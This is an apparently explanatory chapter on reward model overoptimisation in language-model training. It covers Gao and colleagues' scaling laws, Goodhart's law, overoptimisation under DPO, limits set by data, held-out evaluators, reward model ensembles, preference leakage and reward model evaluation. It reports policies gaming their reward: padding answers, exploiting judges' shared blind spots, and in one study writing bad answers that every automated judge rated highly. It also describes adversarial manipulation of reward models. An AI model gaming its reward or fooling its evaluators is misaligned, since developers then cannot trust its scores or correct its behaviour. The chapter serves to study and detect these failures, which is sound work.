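### Replacing the raters with a gold model

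Tracing the whole rise and fall takes many human votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model in place of people. This gold evaluator was the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

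They then raised the proxy's score, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. They set the starting model's average gold score to zero and used the standard deviation of the gold scores as the unit. A proxy's only information about the gold model comes from its labels, just as an ordinary reward model's only information about people comes from their recorded choices.

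On a single prompt, the proxy's score can rise while the gold score falls. One prompt in their data was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the average gold reward was close to

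best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. Roughly speaking, α describes how much quality improves with distance, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. (This β is unrelated to the price of the KL penalty, for which researchers use the same letter.) Both numbers have to be fitted separately for each method and reward model.

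### Where quality peaks

Each peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α / (2β), with a gold reward of α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β × e^(α/β − 1)

The KL divergence for best-of-n can be calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The table uses this formula with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

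| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first 16 samples give 90% of the possible gain. Going from 147 to 1,000 samples loses very little of that gain, but by 60,000 a third of it is gone. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If it did so throughout this example, it would be 2.3 times as high at n = 60,000 as at n = 16, even though the answers would be worse. The curve is quite flat near its peak, so a developer would need many human votes to find the exact peak, but missing it slightly would do little harm.

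For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at which quality peaks grows exponentially with α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at a divergence of 7.4, where the gold reward is 1.36. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to a divergence of 20 and the gold reward there rises to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

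Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran an experiment with n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. It can't hold very near the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

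Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with PPO increase KL divergence at very different rates. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and quality rose and fell at much larger divergences than with best-of-n. A change of wording that affects neither score still adds to the divergence. A KL of 10 may therefore be excessive for best-of-n but conservative for PPO.

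The methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues found that people then judged the methods' answers to be similar in quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. As Gao and colleagues increased the proxy's size, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β.

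More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped less than adding new data. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the loss on test pairs at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of guessing, while training once on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and data. If so, a developer could estimate how robust a reward model is before training a language model on it.

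In a comparison of policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters, gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, even though a larger policy might be expected to exploit a reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from the training because it started from a higher level. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by today's standards.

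Gao and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty, which developers use partly to prevent overoptimisation. More surprisingly, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the training early would have done, but the answers were no better at any given distance. The penalty did raise the proxy's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores.

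Lambert says the opposite, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues measured this, so their result is stronger evidence than a general remark in a textbook, but they warned that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy can change at each step, which may already have had some of the penalty's effect. Either way, a penalty is useful for controlling how far a policy moves, but developers can't use it to determine how far is too far.

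Collecting new comparisons during training may help more. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and before each round trains a new reward model on answers from the current policy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d at the single-round peak of 2.7, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail when the number of rounds, k, is large, because it implies that adding rounds can raise the gold reward without limit. The formula is consistent with Meta's guess that repeated updates to its reward models had kept Llama 2-Chat from exploiting their quirks.

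### Why the scores come apart

Some of the gap would appear even if the reward model's errors were completely random. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the reward model's error, so that its score is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, an answer's expected quality is

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the share is one half. The best-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above average but be only about 1.25 points better. An answer can get the top score by being good or by being lucky, and the winner is usually a bit of both.

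This effect can't make quality fall, because choosing from more answers still raises it. With 1,000 answers, the winner's score would be about 4.6 points above average and its quality about 2.3 points above. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed must have another cause, either errors with a different distribution or errors related to the answers' features.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied the first possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They proved that if very large errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the KL penalty can still bring large real gains. If such errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

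An invented example shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000. A policy that gives it 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08. The penalty stays small because the policy behaves as before 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues report that the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

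The second possibility involves the features that a reward model uses to identify good answers. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the effects behind Goodhart's law into four kinds. Selecting on random error, as above, is the "regressional" kind. Answer length can illustrate two of the others.

Suppose that longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, and that the reward model has seen only answers shorter than 300 words. It learns to score longer answers higher. Training then produces 800-word answers, which get very high scores but are worse than the 300-word ones. This is "extremal" Goodhart, where a relationship that held in the training data breaks down outside it. Gao and colleagues expect that it explains most of the decline in their curves, but they did not test this directly.

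In "causal" Goodhart, the feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. A policy that learns to pad its answers gets more reward without improving them. In the curves, this would look much like random error, though padding could also annoy readers enough to make the answers worse.

In the fourth kind, called "adversarial", the policy actively manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. The warning matters more now that models are far more capable.

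These distinctions affect the remedy. New rounds of comparisons can train a reward model on 800-word answers once the policy has begun to write them. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, though, they don't reduce the loss from random error, which lowers α. Reducing that loss requires a more accurate reward model.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on recorded choices. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It gives each answer an implicit score, which is the price of the KL penalty multiplied by

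log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability)

DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They used Stiennon and colleagues' summary data to train models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the trained models moved away from the starting model. Many of the models trained with weak penalties peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

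Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data don't single out the logarithmic form.

The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was more robust and showed little or no decline under IPO. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made no difference, because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models did better in their experiments too.

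Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that many different policies fit the recorded preferences equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the starting model. One rater preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. The training loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally probable, whether it gives each half the time or rarely gives either and nearly always gives C, which nobody has judged. With real data there are far more possible answers than comparisons, so training can move probability onto answers for which it has no evidence. The researchers saw this happen in a toy problem with a single recorded preference.

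For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of choices that the implicit scores predicted correctly had much relation to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were not useful for detecting the decline. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting other features as well. The researchers ran each configuration only once, which makes small differences between methods unreliable, but the rise and fall appeared across methods and with a different model and dataset.

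### How far can a given amount of data take a policy?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain in quality grows roughly as

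√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is then about σ√(2 log n) better than average when n is large. A KL budget of K allows roughly the equivalent of picking the best of e^K answers, so the gain is limited to about σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any others, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. The smaller of the two limits applies.

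Not every answer suits every prompt. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the exact ceiling is

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7. Letting the policy move further than K = 8.7 can't raise the ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 12%. The researchers also proved that, for large enough budgets, a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

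For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, whose natural logarithm is about 11, and their final policies had divergences of 14 and 18. The numbers are close, but this may be a coincidence, because nobody knows p for their data and PPO uses divergence less efficiently than the theory assumes.

The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. A real reward model can generalize from one answer to similar ones it has never seen, so the ceiling need not apply to it exactly. The case for the formula therefore depends heavily on experiments.

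In those experiments, a 70B reward model stood in for human judges, and the proxies had 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on M comparisons of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward (the 70B model's score) each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

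These results show clearly that returns to data diminish fast, but they are weaker evidence for √log M over log M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, though the difference was not significant. √log M fitted better for the larger proxies. Each curve had only ten points.

Some of the benefit of larger datasets may have come from a greater variety of prompts. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt could see a different curve. The researchers also replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler calculation that reweights existing answers, and they list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

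### How well can a model play the human?

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still bases its account of overoptimisation on Gao and colleagues' curves and the later work on DPO. It describes the curves as proof of Goodhart's law, which is too strong. They show what happened when one family of models optimised proxies for the score of another model, the gold model, which differs from people in several relevant ways.

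These experiments treat the gold model's score as the true one, so they can't detect the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between raters' labels and what people intend. If raters are persuaded by confidently stated mistakes, a gold model trained on their choices will probably reward those mistakes too, and its score will rise as they become more common. Real quality could then peak earlier than the curves suggest.

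The sponge riddle is a small example. With n = 30,000, the proxy picked an answer describing a pothole as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so it counts as an improvement in the data, though most people who know the riddle would disagree.

The proxy and the gold model may also miss the same flaws. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family for both, and they note that the correlation between reward models could make the results misleading. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama model as the gold evaluator and Qwen models as proxies.

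Human labels are also noisier than a model's. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on the choices of crowdworkers, of a single GPT-4 prompt, and of 13 simulated annotators whose choices were reversed at random a quarter of the time. The same kind of annotator then evaluated each policy. With both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators, win rates rose and then fell as the reward increased. The crowdworker result confirms, for general requests, what Stiennon and colleagues found. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, although GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as another person did.

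A developer relying on that GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that much harder optimisation was safe. The prompt also rated best-of-1,024 well above PPO, while people preferred PPO. The team's explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit sooner. Label noise can't be the only cause, since quality also fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold labels had no noise. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, which may have had a similar effect.

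Dubois and colleagues also checked whether people saw the gains measured with simulated annotators. According to the simulated annotators, PPO training raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 36.7% to 46.8%. When crowdworkers judged the best policy from that training, its win rate was 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model. A policy trained on the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and one trained on the crowdworkers' own choices reached 55%. The noisy simulation reproduced the rise and fall seen with human annotators and ranked training methods much as people did, but crowdworkers did not see the improvement it showed for the first policy.

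## Can a second automated evaluator show whether the gains are real?

A policy that has learned to exploit one reward model may not score well on a different one. Developers can therefore check whether the gains also appear on a held-out evaluator, one that supplied no signal during training. Meta used a second reward model this way for Llama 2-Chat. The check costs far less than a round of human ratings, but it works only to the extent that the two evaluators make different mistakes.

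Suppose each evaluator's score is the sum of an answer's true quality, an error that both evaluators make, and an error specific to that evaluator. All three vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer keeps the best of 16 answers by the training evaluator's score, the chosen answer will be about 3.1 points above average on that evaluator, about 2.0 on the held-out evaluator, and about 1.0 in true quality. The drop from 3.1 to 2.0 reflects errors that only the training evaluator makes. Half of the remaining gain comes from the shared error, which the developer can't detect by comparing the two scores.

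Comparing the evaluators on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal their shared errors either. Their scores would have a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation would be the same if they shared no errors and the answers differed more in quality.

A held-out evaluator also becomes less independent if developers use it to choose between versions, because the winning version's score will tend to be too high. Private tests on Chatbot Arena have the same problem.

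### Splitting the preference data in half

Bai and colleagues tried an early version of this check. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies to raise the score from only one of the two. To give both reward models the same zero point, they first subtracted each one's average score on a common set of answers.

The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the training model scored the policy's answers higher on average than the held-out model did. The team repeated this with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found the larger reward models harder to exploit. Policies trained on small reward models eventually scored poorly with the largest one.

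The experiment shows that exploitation had begun by 150,000 samples, but it could have begun earlier. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the two reward models could have learned the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues warned that the models' failures might be correlated and called the experiments inconclusive.

They also compared a later reward model's predictions with people's choices. Crowdworkers talked to pairs of snapshots from different points in training and picked the better reply at each turn. Their choices showed a significant improvement, but the reward model had predicted a much larger one.

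A good part of this gap came from a difference in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' test, the models under comparison wrote every reply. When the team ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' own conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' choices. The rest of the gap came from people and the reward model judging the same text differently. Without this check, a developer may blame the reward model for a difference in prompts, or blame the prompts when the reward model disagrees with people.

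### Fresh comparisons on each new policy

Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the training data contained few answers that good. So roughly every week, they had crowdworkers talk to the latest policies and compare the answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

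The final reward model matched the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the earliest models, 70% of pairs from models that had picked the best of several answers, and 67% of pairs from the regularly retrained policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so accuracy measured on old answers overstates how well a reward model can judge the current policy.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the regularly retrained policies to those trained only on the original data. But the retrained policies had also been trained on about 20% more data, with better settings. To rule out these explanations, the team used identical settings to train one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence, because people rather than the reward model made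 the final judgement. However, the second policy's data included both the retrained policies' answers and the best-of-several answers, so the test doesn't show how much each helped.

A held-out reward model that learned only from an old policy's answers also becomes less reliable as the new policy's answers grow less like them. It needs fresh human labels as much as the reward model used for training does.

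The team also found a warning sign that requires no second evaluator. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. In a test that scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, one policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training comparisons, while its helpfulness scores were well inside their range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A score that few training examples reached may be unreliable, because the reward model was trained on few answers of that kind.

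### How much do related reward models have in common?

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models have in common because of their pretraining. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 per size.

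These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When one model picked the best of several answers, models built on the same pretrained copy scored its choice higher than models built on other copies did. Two models built on different copies disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time. The same effect appeared at every model size.

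Two evaluators that start from the same pretrained model therefore share some errors even before they are trained on human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models in Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment came from base models with the same pretraining data. This means the experiment may have understated how much the policies were exploiting their reward models.

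Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator can also overestimate a policy if it learned from the same preference data as the reward model. They checked their trained policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen it. PaLM 2's judgments showed more deterioration during reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting model. The researchers collected no human ratings, though, so PaLM 2 may also have missed some of the damage.

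### Using several reward models at once

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can also combine several of them during training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning their scores into one reward:

mean: average score

worst case: lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: average score − λ × variance of the scores

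Suppose four of five reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1. If all five give a second answer 2.5 points, the first answer ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher by the other two methods. But if all five models mistakenly gave the first answer 7 points, it would rank higher by all three methods.

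Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7B reward model as the gold evaluator and much smaller proxies. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five proxies with the same base model and training data, differing only in random seed.

They first tested best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The gold score never declined with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted reward, but it did with the mean reward when labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44M-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models.

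With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it, and a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four or five models worked about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

Tracking the variance between an ensemble's scores can also give a developer some warning that a policy is producing overrated answers. When a policy maximised the mean score of the five models, the variance between them grew to between two and a half and three times its initial size, as the policy produced answers that some of them overrated.

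Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic. They built some ensembles from reward models that started from different pretrained copies and others from reward models that shared one copy. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the largest single reward models produced an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting model. Ensembles that averaged the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% with a shared copy and 90% with different copies, as judged by the larger T5 model. How they combined the scores mattered little. During reinforcement learning, the score from the larger T5 model still fell in some runs, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles of different copies.

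Every ensemble failed to prevent some other changes. When the researchers trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. People did not rate these outputs, and some readers like lists, so the conclusion that the changes were for the worse is partly the researchers' judgement.

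The ensembles gave no warning because their members agreed. In the human data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, but far shorter than those the policy eventually wrote. The reward models apparently all extended this trend to lengths for which they had no data. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of quality when a policy's answers differ from the training data. Counts of words, lists and numbers revealed changes that five reward models had not detected.

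### When the judge helped to train the model

An LLM judge can be related to a policy even if it never scored the policy's answers in training. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model to judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats this as a form of contamination. It found that judges were clearly biased towards their "students", the models trained on data the judges had generated. The bias was larger for smaller students and especially hard to detect on subjective questions.

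This differs from self-preference because the judge is reading another model's answers. Hiding model names or excluding the judge's own answers therefore does not prevent it. A developer can look for it by using two judges. Suppose one student learned from judge A's answers and another from judge B's. If each judge prefers its own student, they can't both be right, even if nobody knows which student is better. If both prefer the same student, the result is more reassuring, unless A and B share a bias.

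Training records therefore matter to anyone evaluating a model. Even if a company didn't use a particular judge's verdicts as rewards, text from models in that judge's family may still have shaped its model's style.

### A high score from every automated judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an evaluator that was badly wrong even though it supplied no training signal. The paper tests whether judges that reason before scoring an answer provide better rewards than judges that score it immediately. Its gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, which scored answers from 0 to 9.

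They used about 164,000 of these scored examples to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 14B parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold evaluator's score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them with

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

which is 1 for an exact match and 0 for the largest possible error. Malformed scores earned −1.

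The trained judges then supplied the reward for three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training used about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen and lasted up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the team scored the policies on another 1,000 prompts with both the training judge and the gold evaluator.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges followed the usual pattern of overoptimisation. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold evaluator fell sharply. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. KL penalties didn't prevent the fall either, at any of the four strengths tested with that judge and the Llama policy.

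With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold score rose along with the training score, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly to a very high level. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the gold score rose and then declined, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of that size. By the standard of the earlier gold-model experiments, the larger reasoning judges had solved the problem.

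The team then tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard v2.0, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The benchmark differs from the training set-up in its prompts, its judge and its use of pairwise comparison. In the table, "scoring judge" means the 4B reasoning judge, and "pairwise judge" means an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers two at a time. All figures include the benchmark's style correction.

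| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 47.9% |

An 8B model wrote bad answers that exploited weaknesses shared by several LLM judges, and so it outscored several of the leading models of early 2025 at creative writing. Without the style correction, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored even higher, at 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

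Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the outputs. The 100 they inspected from the policy trained with the scoring judge consistently showed the same problem. The gold evaluator's instructions already included a check for answers written to manipulate the score. The team strengthened those instructions several times, but the evaluator still did not detect the problem.

The gold evaluator was not independent of the judges, because they had learned from its scores. The reasoning judges had also learned from its reasoning. When the team trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the gold score fell during policy training, much as it had with non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that detailed supervision makes a better judge. The judges may also have copied the gold evaluator's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that a policy trained to satisfy them learned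 to exploit the gold evaluator too.

GPT-4.1's verdicts are more worrying because it had no part in the training. But it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may have more in common than two judges from different companies. The team did not use Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge. It is also unclear how often this happens, since the two Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark. Still, a developer who saw only the training judge's score, the gold score and the benchmark result would have seen three automated measures agree and had no reason to doubt them.

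### Do rubrics make the reward harder to exploit?

A rubric gives the judge explicit criteria, which might leave a policy less room to exploit vague impressions of quality. Liu and colleagues tested this by having the gold evaluator write a rubric for each prompt. They gave these rubrics to a 14B non-reasoning judge, both when training the judge and when using it to train policies.

The rubrics improved the judge's agreement with the gold evaluator, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha rose from 0.417 to 0.609 for the original Qwen3 14B, and from 0.878 to 0.897 for the version trained on the gold evaluator's scores. But policies trained with the rubric-aided judge still earned high rewards from it while their gold scores fell.

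A rubric specifies what a judge should look for, but the judge can still be wrong about whether an answer has it. If a criterion requires accurate claims, a judge that can't recognise false ones will reward confident errors with or without the rubric. The test was narrow, though, because a model wrote the rubrics and the judge used each one to give a single overall score without reasoning. Many developers instead have a judge assess each criterion separately, and human experts may write better criteria. The result shows that adding a rubric to a weak judge is not enough, but it leaves open how well rubrics work with a strong one.

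### Why accuracy on a test set predicts training results poorly

The trained judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment all agreed well with the gold evaluator on ordinary answers, and the small differences between them did not predict what happened in training.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gold evaluator | Gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | fell |
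| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold evaluator's reasoning | 0.860 | fell |

The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it scored far higher under the gold evaluator than those trained with the 14B non-reasoning judge.

A test set contains answers collected before training, whereas training pushes a policy toward new answers that score highly. Suppose reward model A picks the worse answer in 20% of test pairs, always by a small margin. Reward model B does so in only 18%, but it gives an enormous score to any answer that ends with a certain useless phrase, which appears in no test answer. B looks better on the test, but a policy trained on it may learn to end every answer with that phrase.

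Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts results. (This is not the team that studied how RLHF can mislead people.) They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold evaluator while the other nine served as proxies, for 90 pairings in all. For each pairing they calculated

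gain in gold score from training on the proxy / gain in gold score from training on the gold model

A ratio of 1 means the proxy did as well as the gold model would have, and a negative ratio means training made the policy worse. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this kind of result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore somewhat useful, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

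If a reward model's errors were purely random and normally distributed, accuracy would be enough. The equations that Wen and colleagues derive for this case reduce to

share of the apparent gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

so a reward model that agrees with the gold evaluator on 75% of pairs would deliver half of the gain it reports, and one that agrees on 90% would deliver about nine tenths. The experiments didn't follow this curve closely. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell however many answers the proxies chose from. With another, it fell for nearly all of them. The errors must therefore have differed in kind as well as in number.

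The most informative test pairs depended on the training method. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicted results best when the better answer in each pair was middling and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it predicted results best when the better answer was among the best and the worse one was middling. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model scores good answers for more of the training. Using five answers per prompt instead of two also helped slightly, raising the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 on most measures.

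Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied mathematics, where an answer key can serve as the gold evaluator. They took 14 existing reward models and had each pick from up to 1,024 answers per problem. They then plotted the reward model's score and the true accuracy against distance from the starting model, using Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula for the curves, and defined

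degree of overoptimisation = area between the two curves / area under the true one

Reward models with a lower overoptimisation value gave better results in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Calculating this value takes over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so the team looked for a test that could predict it with less computation. They compared 16 test designs, which differed in where the right and wrong answers came from. The table gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimisation that a linear fit to the test scores explains, for six of the designs and two policies.

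| Right answers | Wrong answers | r², Mistral 7B policy | r², Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Human-written, redone by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| Human-written, redone by GPT-4o | one, from a random model | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| Human-written, redone by GPT-4o | nine, from random models | 0.936 | 0.804 |
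| three, from random models | three, from random models | 0.943 | 0.841 |

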